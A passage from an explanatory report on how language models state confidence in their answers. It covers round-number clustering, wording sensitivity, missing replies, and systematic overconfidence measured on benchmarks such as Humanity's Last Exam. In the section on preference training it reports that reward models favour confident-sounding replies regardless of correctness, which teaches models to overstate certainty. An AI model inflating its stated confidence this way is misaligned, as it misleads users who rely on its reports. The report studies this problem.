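Some prompts have the model choose from a list of phrases, which the researcher then converts to numbers. Tian and colleagues based the numbers on a survey of 123 people, who said what probability they associated with each phrase. In the version that Xia and colleagues list, "almost certain" becomes 95%, "highly likely" 90%, "likely" 70% and "about even" 50%. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*) showed models their own answers again and had them choose one of ten classes, from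 "no chance" to "almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. To average such classes, a researcher has to pick a number within each band, such as the midpoint.

Converting confidence phrases to percentages limits the forecast. If the top phrase counts as 95%, the average can't exceed 95%, even for a model that gets 99% right. For an overconfident model, this cap may make the forecast more accurate by lowering it.

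For GPT-3.5, stating confidence in words gave a lower ECE than stating it as a single number on all three datasets. For Llama 2, using words raised ECE from 7.1 to 17.9 points on TriviaQA but lowered it from 19.6 to 7.1 on SciQ, as one would expect if words reduced the model's stated confidence on both. Tian and colleagues also replaced the survey's value for each phrase with the accuracy they measured for it. This cut GPT-3.5's ECE on TruthfulQA from 30.6 to 12.5 points, but measuring accuracy requires graded answers.

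### Asking repeatedly

Asking for each confidence several times and averaging the replies helps little, because averaging over the questions already removes most of the random variation. Suppose a model's stated confidence in the same answer varies from one request to the next with a standard deviation of 10 points. Over 400 questions, this adds a standard error of 10/√400, or 0.5 points, to the average. Asking five times reduces it to about 0.2 points. The firm would pay five times as much to reduce the standard error by 0.3 points, and any bias would remain.

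Repeated answers are more useful, because the model may give a different answer each time. Suppose it answers "What is 952 − 55?" three times and gives 897 with 90% confidence, 897 with 80% and 907 with 70%. The average of all three confidences is 80%, but that includes the confidence in 907. The average for 897 alone is 85%, and the agreement, the share of answers that are 897, is 67%. Xiong and colleagues divide the total confidence in 897 by the total confidence in all the answers, which gives 1.7/2.4, or 71%. They call this "Avg-Conf", although it is closer to sampling agreement than to an average of stated confidences. Halving every confidence would not change the result, and if the confidences were all the same, the result would equal the agreement exactly.

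### Ratings of effort and ability

A user can ask a model to rate more than its confidence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave 12 models 38 tasks in eight domains, including coding, mathematics, science and understanding people. The models included GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and open models with as few as 3 billion parameters. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10: the effort it had spent, how well it understood the problem, its ability to solve it, how pleasant the task was, the effect on its self-esteem, the effect on its goals, and its confidence.

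They then measured how well each rating separated right answers from wrong ones. On standard tasks, the best rating for each model had an AUROC that averaged 0.10 higher than confidence's for proprietary models and 0.08 higher for open ones. On hard tasks, the gains were 0.07 and 0.09. Effort and ability were most often the best ratings. These gains somewhat overstate what a user could expect, since picking the best of seven ratings for each model requires knowing which answers were right. A user without labels would have to choose a rating in advance, and the researchers recommend effort if nothing is known about the task. For tasks that depend on recall, ability and confidence did better.

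The study also retested three of the 2023 prompts on four models and a subset of the tasks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, confidence in each step or four guesses gave a higher AUROC than asking for confidence plainly. But a plain rating of effort or ability did about as well or better. For Qwen 3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B, effort ratings reached AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.83, well above any confidence prompt. These results support the claim that the 2023 prompts help, at least for discrimination. They don't show whether the prompts still bring average confidence closer to accuracy, because AUROC doesn't depend on how high the ratings are overall.

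The study does compare levels for the plain ratings. These are the gaps between rescaled rating and accuracy, averaged over the 12 models:

| Rating | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, reversed | −0.2 points | +12.8 points |
| Ability | +14.1 points | +39.2 points |
| Confidence | +20.5 points | +42.4 points |

Forecasts based on effort were much less optimistic than those based on confidence. Their average error on standard tasks was near zero, but partly because errors for different models cancelled out, and the typical size of the gap was 7.8 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, confidence was more accurate than effort on standard tasks, at 2.5 points too low compared with 16.9 for effort.

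An effort rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any probability of being right. To turn effort ratings into a forecast, Bhattacharyya and colleagues had to assume that more effort means less chance of success, reverse the scale, and stretch each model's ratings to run from 0 to 1. If a model's average effort over 400 questions is 4, its lowest rating is 2 and its highest is 7, the average is (4 − 2)/(7 − 2), or 40% of the way up the range, which reverses to a forecast of 60%. If the model then rates one more question 10, the average hardly changes, but the range now runs from 2 to 10, so this one difficult question raises the forecast by 15 points, to 75%.

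The confidence row is stretched in the same way. If a model's confidence ratings run from 7 to 10 and average 9, the rescaled value is 67%, though most readers would take "9 out of 10" to mean 90%. The gaps in the table are therefore not exactly the signed gaps defined earlier. Turning effort ratings into a real forecast would require graded answers to measure how often the model is right at each rating.

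### How much wording matters

Prompts that mean the same thing can produce different confidences. Xia and colleagues fixed each model's answer and then asked for its confidence in seven ways. Some prompts changed the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 10 or 0% to 100%), some replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two gave a list of phrases to choose from. For a typical question, the seven confidences had a standard deviation of 9.6 points, averaged across models. It was 5.5 points for GPT-4o and 24.9 for OLMo 7B, a small open model. For one GPT-4o answer, the stated confidence ranged from 5% to 95% depending on the prompt.

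These figures describe single questions, but the firm wants to know how far the average over 400 questions moves. If the changes were unrelated from one question to the next, they would mostly cancel, and a spread of 9.6 points per question would shrink to about 9.6/√400, or 0.5 points, in the average. If a new wording raised or lowered every confidence together, the average would move by the full 9.6 points. The spread of the average can't be larger than that, by the same triangle inequality that makes ECE an upper bound on the signed gap. For GPT-4o the limit is 5.5 points.

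The true figure is likely to be well above the minimum, because a change of wording tends to shift many confidences in the same direction. For example, a list of options that ends at 95% lowers the confidence of every answer that would have received 100%. The large differences in ECE between Tian and colleagues' prompts are also hard to explain unless the average confidence changed, although those prompts differed in more than wording.

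Xia and colleagues found that confidences stayed more closely related when only the scale or the key word changed than when the prompt switched to phrases. In a similar test, Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared ratings on the 1 to 10 scale with ratings in words. Agreement on the confidence ratings, where 1 means identical, was 0.95 for GPT-5.2 mini, 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.78 for Llama 3.3 70B. So wording may be a smaller problem with stronger models, though the average could still shift by a few points even when individual ratings agree closely.

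A forecast should come with the exact prompt used and the results of several other prompts. Suppose a firm tries five reasonable wordings and gets average confidences of 91%, 88%, 86%, 84% and 79%. It should report 86%, with a range of 79% to 91% over five wordings, because a single figure would hide how much the result depends on the wording. Reporting the range also prevents someone from trying all five and giving only the result they like best. But the range measures only sensitivity to wording, and all five forecasts would be too high if the model's accuracy were 70%.

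Xia and colleagues kept the answers fixed and varied only a second request, which asked for confidence. This helps because changing the wording of a prompt that asks for both an answer and a confidence may also change the accuracy. For monthly monitoring, the firm should keep using one prompt, since a new one could easily move the average by more than the 0.7 points that set off the alarm in the earlier example.

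### Replies without a usable number

Some replies contain no confidence that a program can read. The model may refuse, leave out the number, write a paragraph instead or reach its length limit. Researchers usually drop such replies, so the average covers only the remaining questions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left out Llama 3.2 3B's result for one category of tasks because the model produced fewer than 25 valid replies.

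Leaving out questions without a usable reply would do little harm if those questions were random, but a model is more likely to decline a question when it is unsure. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence predicted which questions four models would decline when the prompt allowed it. When they altered the internal activity of one of these models, Gemma 3 27B, it declined less often if pushed towards high confidence and more often if pushed towards low confidence. Long, difficult questions may also produce more badly formatted replies.

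Suppose the firm sends 400 questions and gets answers to all of them, but 80 replies have no readable confidence. These happen to be the harder questions:

| | Questions | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable confidence | 320 | 90% | 256 | 80% |
| No readable confidence | 80 | 70% (if it could be read) | 32 | 40% |
| All questions | 400 | 86% | 288 | 72% |

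The firm sees only the first row and forecasts 90%. With all the confidences, it would have forecast 86%. The true accuracy is 72%, so the error is 18 points, and the missing replies account for 4 of them. A researcher with an answer key who dropped the same 80 questions from both the average confidence and the accuracy would report a gap of 10 points.

Refusals need separate treatment because they contain no answer that could be right. If the 80 replies were all refusals, the model would answer only 256 of the 400 questions correctly, or 64%. The firm could then multiply the average confidence by the share of questions answered, which gives 90% × 80% = 72%. This is a forecast of accuracy on all 400 questions, whereas the 90% applies only to the questions the model answered.

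The firm can also calculate how much the missing numbers could change the average. If they were all 0%, the average over the 400 questions would be 72%, and if they were all 100%, it would be 92%. With only 8 replies missing instead of 80, the range would be 88.2% to 90.2%, which is narrow enough to ignore. Asking again for the missing numbers takes little effort and narrows the range further.

A misread number is worse than an unreadable one because nobody notices the error. A reply of "1" means 100% on a scale from 0 to 1, 10% on a scale from 0 to 10 and 1% on a percentage scale. These scales are easy to mix up. Xia and colleagues describe their "certainty" prompt as using a scale from 0 to 1, but the printed wording asks for a number between 0 and 10. If the firm's program read 20 replies of "1" as 1% instead of 100%, the average over 400 questions would drop by about 5 points.

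## Stated values that cluster at round numbers

A model that could state any whole number from 0 to 100 uses very few of them. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, labeled 872 film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and stated its confidence in each label. It used eight values: 60%, 65%, 70%, 75%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 98%. It stated 95% for more than half of the reviews.

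The model used similarly few values on three larger datasets: 11 for 2,210 reviews with five possible labels, 11 for 8,604 pairs of a shopping query and a product, and 12 for 6,000 questions to be sorted by topic. On average, its five most common values covered 92% of the answers. Merdjanovska and colleagues found a share of 96% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models reasoned first, these shares fell only to 89% and 90%.

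Newer models show the same pattern. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions from MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and TruthfulQA:

| Model | Most common value | Its share | Share of top three values | Distinct values | Multiples of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 96.5% |
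| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 88.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 90.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 92.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 95.3% |

In the extreme case, a model barely varies its stated confidence. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested nine models on up to three sets of yes/no questions each. The median number of distinct confidence levels was six, but GPT-5 nano had only one on each of the three sets.

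### Rounding hardly moves the average

Suppose a model has some exact confidence in each answer and writes the nearest multiple of five. Each written value is then at most 2.5 points from the exact one, so the average is also off by at most 2.5 points.

The error is usually much smaller, because rounding raises some values and lowers others. If the rounding errors are spread evenly between −2.5 and +2.5 points, their standard deviation is 5/√12, or 1.4 points. Over 400 independent questions, that adds a standard error of 0.07 points to the average. The errors fail to cancel only if the exact confidences are bunched together. A model with an exact confidence of 97% in every answer would write 95% each time, and the average would be 2 points too low.

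Rounding to the nearest five could account for at most 2.5 points of the 9-point gap that Michael and colleagues found between average confidence and accuracy. It could change the difference between two tasks' averages by at most 5 points, and only if it raised one average by 2.5 points and lowered the other by 2.5.

### Compression into a narrow band

The real problem for the forecast is that the few values a model uses are close together. Suppose a model only ever writes 95% or 90%. On one task it gives 60% of its answers a 95 and 40% a 90, and on a second task the shares are reversed:

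first task: 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 90 = 93.0

second task: 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 90 = 92.0

The averages differ by one point, whatever the difference in accuracy between the two tasks. If the model gets 90% of the first task right and 60% of the second, the difficulty slope is 1/30. The forecast is 3 points too high for the first task and 32 points too high for the second. Any mix of the two stated values would give a forecast of at least 90%.

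With 400 questions per task, the firm could still detect the one-point difference. It might also learn from graded tasks that one point of confidence corresponds to 30 points of accuracy. But the same conversion would multiply every other influence on the average by 30. If a change in the prompt's wording lowered the average by half a point, the firm would infer a 15-point fall in accuracy.

Rounding alone doesn't have this effect. A calibrated model that uses only multiples of ten, but uses the full range from 0% to 100%, gives a perfect forecast. The range matters, and it is small for the six models in the table. According to Dai and Wang, the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's confidences covered only 12.4 points of the scale, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's covered 6.9.

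In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 8B after training it with a reward for calibrated confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Rounding can't explain why confidence fell so much less than accuracy.

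### Ties and thresholds

Some methods use the share of answers above a confidence threshold instead of the average confidence, either to decide which answers to accept or to forecast accuracy. Clustering affects these methods much more than it affects averaging, because a threshold can't separate answers with the same stated confidence. If 60% of the answers have a stated confidence of 95 and 40% have 90, the share above a threshold can only be 0%, 60% or 100%, so no threshold could match an accuracy of 78%.

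The share of answers above a cutoff can also change abruptly. Suppose a new prompt makes the model write 90 wherever it used to write 95. The average falls by 3 points, from 93 to 90, but the share of answers above 92 falls from 60% to zero.

For example, if a user rejects the least confident 23.6% of Qwen3 32B's labels for film reviews, 97.9% of the rest are right. To get at least 98% right, the user has to move to the next available threshold and reject 39.7%.

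Ties can even change which method looks best. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five sources of confidence using the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as a user rejects more and more of the least confident ones. A larger area under the curve is better. With many ties, the curve has only a few real points, and the area depends on how one fills the spaces between them. Many researchers draw straight lines. The alternative is a step, which holds accuracy constant until the next threshold that a user can actually choose. These are the averages for Qwen3 32B over the four datasets:

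| Source of confidence | Area, straight lines | Rank | Area, steps | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four answers | 0.808 | 1 | 0.683 | 5 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 2 | 0.713 | 4 |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | 0.757 | 3 | 0.731 | 2 |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 | 4 | 0.734 | 1 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 5 | 0.723 | 3 |

Agreement among four answers falls from first to last when the curve is drawn with steps instead of straight lines. Agreement can take at most four values, so many questions tie, and the curve by convention ends at 100% accuracy when a user rejects everything. Suppose all four answers agree on 80% of the questions and 75% of those answers are right. A straight line from 75% to 100% across that block adds 10 points to the area under the curve. Steps are fairer here because no user could obtain that extra accuracy.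 Rejecting some of the tied answers at random would leave accuracy at 75% on average. Averaging stated confidence doesn't require this choice, because a mean uses tied values as they are.

### Why the values cluster

Xiong and colleagues suggested in 2023 that models imitate the way people talk about confidence. They noted that the stated values, nearly all multiples of five, resembled patterns other researchers had found in the kind of text used to train GPT models. This explanation is plausible, but the resemblance is fairly weak evidence for it, and they didn't test it by changing the training text.

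Another possible cause is the scale in the prompt, since "0 to 100" encourages round numbers. Dai and Wang tested this with irregular scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, the share of multiples of five in GPT-5.2's replies fell from 94.2% to 76.8%. On a scale from 3 to 38, it fell to 58.3%, although only 7 of the 36 available numbers (19%) are multiples of five. The scale therefore contributes to the clustering, but most of the preference for round numbers remains when the scale changes.

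Models also adapt poorly to changes in what a scale means. When the prompt defined 60 as no confidence and 100 as certainty, the models kept writing numbers near the top. A 95 on that scale converts to (95 − 60)/40, or 87.5%, so if a model kept writing 95, the forecast would fall by 7.5 points even though the replies hadn't changed.

A third explanation is that models have learned to favour certain number tokens, whatever their confidence. Dai and Wang examined the most likely tokens at the point where Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B write their confidence, and found that more than 92% of those tokens' combined probability was on multiples of five. Across conditions, this share correlated strongly with how often the models wrote multiples of five. But models generate their answers from these probabilities, so the correlation would exist whatever caused the preference. Showing that it comes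 from frequent numbers in the training text would require counting them, which the study didn't do. This explanation also overlaps with imitation, since people wrote most of the text that made some numbers frequent.

Sampling tokens randomly doesn't remove the pattern either. GPT-5.2 still gave multiples of five 88.1% of the time at a temperature of 1, a setting that makes its replies more varied.

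The token probabilities of the answers don't cluster in this way. Michael and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of them were multiples of 5%. We would expect this of any continuous quantity, but it suggests that the coarseness arises when the model states its confidence.

### Do extra digits carry information?

Asking for more precise numbers can make stated confidence less reliable. Sun and colleagues asked for three decimal places, converted each confidence to a probability of "yes", and measured how well these probabilities ranked the questions whose answer was yes above the others. The ranking got worse in all six combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4o mini on biomedical questions, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.936 to 0.580. Guessing would score at least 0.62, the approximate share of questions whose answer was yes. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their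 Confidence* (2025) found that calibration generally worsened when models stated a probability such as "0.95" instead of choosing among confidence bands, both for models that reason first and for those that don't.

A coarser scale may work better. Dai and Wang found that expected calibration error was lowest for all six models on a scale from 0 to 20. It fell from 8 to 5 points for GPT-5.2 and from 15 to 11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each step on this scale is worth five percentage points, so the models could only give multiples of five percent. The improvement is therefore further evidence that rounding isn't what makes the forecast poor. The size of the improvement is less certain because some correct answers may have been graded as wrong. Dai and Wang report that GPT-5.2 solved 78% of the GSM8K problems, but the much older GPT-4 had solved more than 90% of them in 2023.

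Other results for short scales are less encouraging. When Merdjanovska and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 9, the five most common values made up 99% of both models' answers, and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve barely changed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models on problems with a known correct probability. With smaller scales, the models repeated numbers from the prompt much less often, but their estimates were further from the correct values.

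Averaging repeated statements produces finer values. When Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged four replies per question, the share of the five most common values fell from 92% to 45% for Qwen3 32B and from 96% to 42% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The averages also separated right from wrong answers slightly better, but calibration error rose by 0.3 points for both models, and the method took about four times as much compute. Asking for several estimates in one reply takes less compute, but Jhang notes that these estimates depend on each other. In one example, a model asked directly for a probability wrote 2%. Asked for five weighted estimates, it gave values from 0.5% to 5% with a weighted mean of 1.925%. The extra decimals come from the arithmetic and are no reason to trust the second figure more.

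If the provider returns token probabilities, a user can recover finer values from a single reply. Suppose a model writes "95%", and its tokenizer treats each digit as a separate token. For the first digit it gave 9 a probability of 0.80, 8 a probability of 0.15 and 7 a probability of 0.05. For the second it gave 5 a probability of 0.7, 0 a probability of 0.2 and 8 a probability of 0.1. The expected value is

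10 × (9 × 0.80 + 8 × 0.15 + 7 × 0.05) + (5 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.1) = 87.5 + 4.3 = 91.8

Merdjanovska and colleagues propose this calculation and note that it is an approximation. The probabilities for the second digit are calculated with 9 as the first digit, and they might be different after an 8. *ConfTuner* (2025) avoids this problem for models that write each number from 0 to 100 as one token, by computing a probability for each of the 101 numbers and rescaling them to add up to 1. A one-digit scale also avoids it. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, Grossman and Chen (2026) take the expected value of a confidence from 1 to 9 and use it to weight a model's rating of a text.

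For Qwen3 32B, using expected values raised the number of distinct confidences on the film reviews from 8 to 630. A user could then reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. Over the four datasets, AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670, so the extra digits carry a little information about which answers are right. Calibration barely improved, with the error falling from 23.5 to 23.4 points.

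None of these remedies does much to widen the range of a model's confidences. Widening it would probably require training, but ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to do this because a model learns only from the replies it tries. Wang and colleagues found that three open models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, and they prove that the less often a model writes a value, the less a reward can change that frequency. They therefore first trained the model on its own replies with new confidences written in. Each new confidence was halfway between the model's success rate on that question, measured over 50 attempts, and that answer's grade, which was 100% if right and 0% if wrong. With a success rate of 60%, a right answer got 80% and a wrong one 30%. They also used equal numbers of examples for each confidence value, so the model would practise low values as often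 as high ones.

Reinforcement learning then lowered calibration error across 16 sets of questions, and average confidence followed accuracy more closely from set to set. The law firm couldn't do this itself with a proprietary model, because it requires access to the model's weights and thousands of graded answers.

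## Systematic overconfidence

In most published results, a language model's average stated confidence is higher than its accuracy, sometimes by a very large margin. Because these errors are mostly in the same direction, they do not cancel out across forecasts.

### The gap on newly generated questions

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between stated confidence and accuracy on questions that models were unlikely to have met in training. A program took facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and combined them by rules of logic into 10,000 yes/no questions. Five models answered each question and stated the probability that their answer was correct. People recruited online did the same for ten questions each, drawn from a subset of 2,000.

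| | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | +59 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | +33 points |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | +30 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | +23 points |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | +22 points |
| People | 66% | 70% | +4 points |

(GPT-4o's gap differs from the other two figures by a point because of rounding.)

The standard error of each model's gap is about half a point, so chance does not explain the gaps. The three GPT models had almost the same average confidence, although o1 was right twice as often as GPT-3.5. The gap was smaller for o1 only because it got more answers right, since its average confidence was the highest in the table.

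GPT-3.5's result is odd, because random guessing would get about half of these questions right. Something about the questions must have systematically misled it, so the 59-point gap is probably a poor guide to how it would do on other tasks. All five models also date from 2024 or earlier.

GPT-4o's individual confidences did contain some information. When it stated 100%, its predicted accuracy was 80%, and each 10-point drop in confidence went with a drop in accuracy of about 26 points, so its predicted accuracy at a stated 90% was only about 54%. When people stated 100%, they were right 81% of the time, but their accuracy fell by only about 5 points for each 10-point drop in confidence. They also stated 50% for nearly 35% of their answers.

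Sun and colleagues interpret the models' steep slope as a Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know least about a subject to overrate themselves most. A simpler description is that the models' stated confidence stayed near the top of the scale while their success rates varied widely, which would produce the same slope with or without a Dunning-Kruger effect.

### Predicting success before and during a task

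In those experiments the models rated answers they had already given. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked for confidence before the models attempted the tasks. They showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python programming tasks from BigCodeBench. For each task, they told the model not to solve it, warned that a wrong prediction of success could lead to "a very costly mistake", and asked how likely it was to solve the task in one attempt. The model attempted the task separately.

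Every model's average prediction was higher than the share of tasks it solved. Among the Claude models, the gap shrank as general ability rose, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The researchers switched off reasoning for this experiment, since a reasoning model could have solved the task before writing its prediction.

They then tested whether experiencing failure would reduce overconfidence. A model received nine job offers in a row, each paying $1 for correct code and costing $1 for incorrect code. It predicted its success, chose whether to accept, and learned the result of each job it took. The researchers selected the tasks so that the model could solve half of them on average. At the ninth offer, every model's average prediction was still above 50%. GPT-4.1's average had hardly changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's had fallen somewhat, and by the fifth offer the model was accepting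 only about half the jobs. The law firm could try showing a model its past mistakes, but the model's average stated confidence would probably remain above its accuracy.

The last experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a fault in real software. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventual success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as a model learned more about the task. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved, but it also rose slowly on tasks they later failed. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

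For long tasks, the forecast depends on when the user asks the model for its confidence. With one of the Sonnet models, a firm would get a higher average for the same finished tasks if it asked late rather than at the start.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The most widely published calibration figures for recent models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions assembled by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Each model states its confidence along with its answer. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard page with an update from September 2026, lists accuracy next to a calibration error for most models. The top three are:

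| Place | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 39 points |
| 2 | 46.5% | 20 points |
| 3 | 46.4% | 51 points |

These are root-mean-square (RMS) errors, not signed gaps. Each is the square root of the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy across bins. An RMS error is never smaller than ECE with the same bins, so it is also an upper bound on the signed gap. The first-place model's average stated confidence therefore can't have been more than 54.8 + 39, or about 94%.

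Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ a lot in how well their confidence matches their results. The models in second and third place are nearly equal in accuracy, but ECE is at most 20 points for the second and at least 26 points for the third. The lower bound for the third is 0.51², because a difference between 0 and 1 gets smaller when squared.

An encyclopedia entry, *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives Scale AI's figures from February 2026 by name. Adding the error to the accuracy gives the highest average confidence each model could have had:

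| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 points | 89% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 points | 84% |

Accuracy varies by a factor of ten in this table, but the last column stays between 80% and 96%. The true averages may be lower, but the pattern suggests that calibration errors fell mainly because newer models got more questions right, and much less because they stated lower confidence. In August 2025, the best accuracy on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page was 25.3%, with a calibration error of 50 points. A model with twice that accuracy could be overconfident by at most about 49 points on average, even if it stated 100% confidence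 in every answer.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

None of these gaps would carry over to the law firm's contracts, because of how the exam's organisers chose the questions. According to Scale Labs, human reviewers considered an exact-answer question only if several leading models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. Early scores were therefore low. Texas A&M University (2026) gives 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for o1.

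Choosing test questions because a model got them wrong makes even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, states 80% confidence in every answer, and gets 800 right. If the test's creators keep only the 200 questions it got wrong, its average confidence on the finished test is still 80%, but its accuracy is zero, so the gap between the two grows from zero to 80 percentage points.

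Filtering affects a newer model less if that model played no part in it, though the newer model will still tend to do worse on the same questions. Suppose it also states 80% on all 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, but these include only 100 of the 200 that survived the filter. Its stated confidence is then 30 points above its accuracy on the test but equal to its accuracy on the full set. So part of the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam since 2025 may reflect that newer models are less similar to the ones used to filter the test.

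Errors in the answer key also widen the gap between stated confidence and measured accuracy, because marking a right answer wrong lowers measured accuracy without changing confidence. The *Humanity's Last Exam* entry reports that an investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The exam's team partly replicated this finding.

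The exam is still useful for comparing models, and it shows that a model can be very confident on questions far beyond its ability. But the firm doesn't collect its questions by keeping the ones that models get wrong, so subtracting 40 points from every forecast because of this leaderboard would probably do more harm than good.

### Imitation and preference training

Xiong and colleagues proposed that models imitate the way people talk about confidence. This could explain the models' overconfidence as well as their use of round numbers. Models can't simply be copying human overconfidence, because the people in the five-model study overestimated themselves by only 4 points. But people may well write mostly about things they are sure of, and models learn from what people write.

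Another candidate is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to continue text. They then train it on examples of good replies and usually on human preferences between replies. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The questions came from MMLU and had four options each. The researchers obtained a confidence for every option and calculated ECE over all of them. Averaged over the six models, the results in percentage points are:

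| Source of confidence | Base model | Instruction-tuned, plain text | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the options | 6 | 19 | 22 |
| Stated percentage | 39 | 55 | 61 |

Instruction tuning made calibration much worse, and chat format made it slightly worse still. However, the stated percentages were already 39 points off in the base models, before any preference training. This fits the imitation theory, although base models may also write numbers that have little to do with the question, because they have not been trained to answer such requests.

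The comparison also doesn't separate preference training from the rest of instruction tuning. To explain how preference training could cause overconfidence, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who studied reward models. These are programs that learn to predict which replies people prefer and then score a language model's replies during training. They often favoured confident replies whether or not they were correct. If "Confidence: 95%" gets a higher score than "Confidence: 60%" for the same wrong answer, training will teach the model to write 95%. This mechanism is convincing, but it's unclear how many of the 59 or 22 points it accounts for.

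### Rating one's own answer

A model may also be biased towards an answer that is presented as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this by showing each model an MMLU question with one of its four options as the answer. The answer appeared either in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. The model then rated its confidence that the answer was correct. They repeated this for all four options.

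Exactly one of the four options is right, so the model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. When the answers appeared as the model's own, the confidences added up to between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method of measuring confidence. When the answers appeared as the user's, the totals were about 135% to 243%.

Dividing by four gives the average confidence per option. It was 50% to 79% when the options were presented as the model's own and 34% to 61% when they were presented as the user's, though only 25% of the options were right. Attributing the answers to the user removed a good part of the overconfidence, but average confidence was still 9 to 36 points too high.

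The researchers assigned the models all four options in turn, so the models hadn't chosen most of these answers. The effect also appeared on three sets of questions without listed options, where stated percentages were 8 to 17 points higher on average for the model's own answers. For GPT-5.2, tested on MMLU, the difference was 11 points. The prompts differed in wording as well as in speaker. The model rated "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

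This bias may explain why, in the 2023 studies, a second turn made GPT-3.5's calibration worse while a fresh conversation improved GPT-4's.

The law firm could do the same by pasting the model's answer into a new message and asking how likely it is to be correct, which would take a second call per question. The average would probably fall, but nobody could predict by how much. On MMLU, the difference in stated percentages was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the difference for Qwen3 30B was less than a point.

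Attachment to an answer can't fully explain the overconfidence, since the models in Barkan and colleagues' first experiment were overconfident before they answered. But it may add to an existing bias. Barkan and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before.

### Certainty as the default

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) looked for a cause of overconfidence inside a small model, Qwen3 4B. The test used short stories in which the facts either settle a question or leave it open. In one open case, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box but not the white one, so the model should be uncertain whether it is in the blue one. Across the open cases, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in a sentence and 27% of the time when it could reply "I don't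 know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave a 5 in 80% of the open cases.

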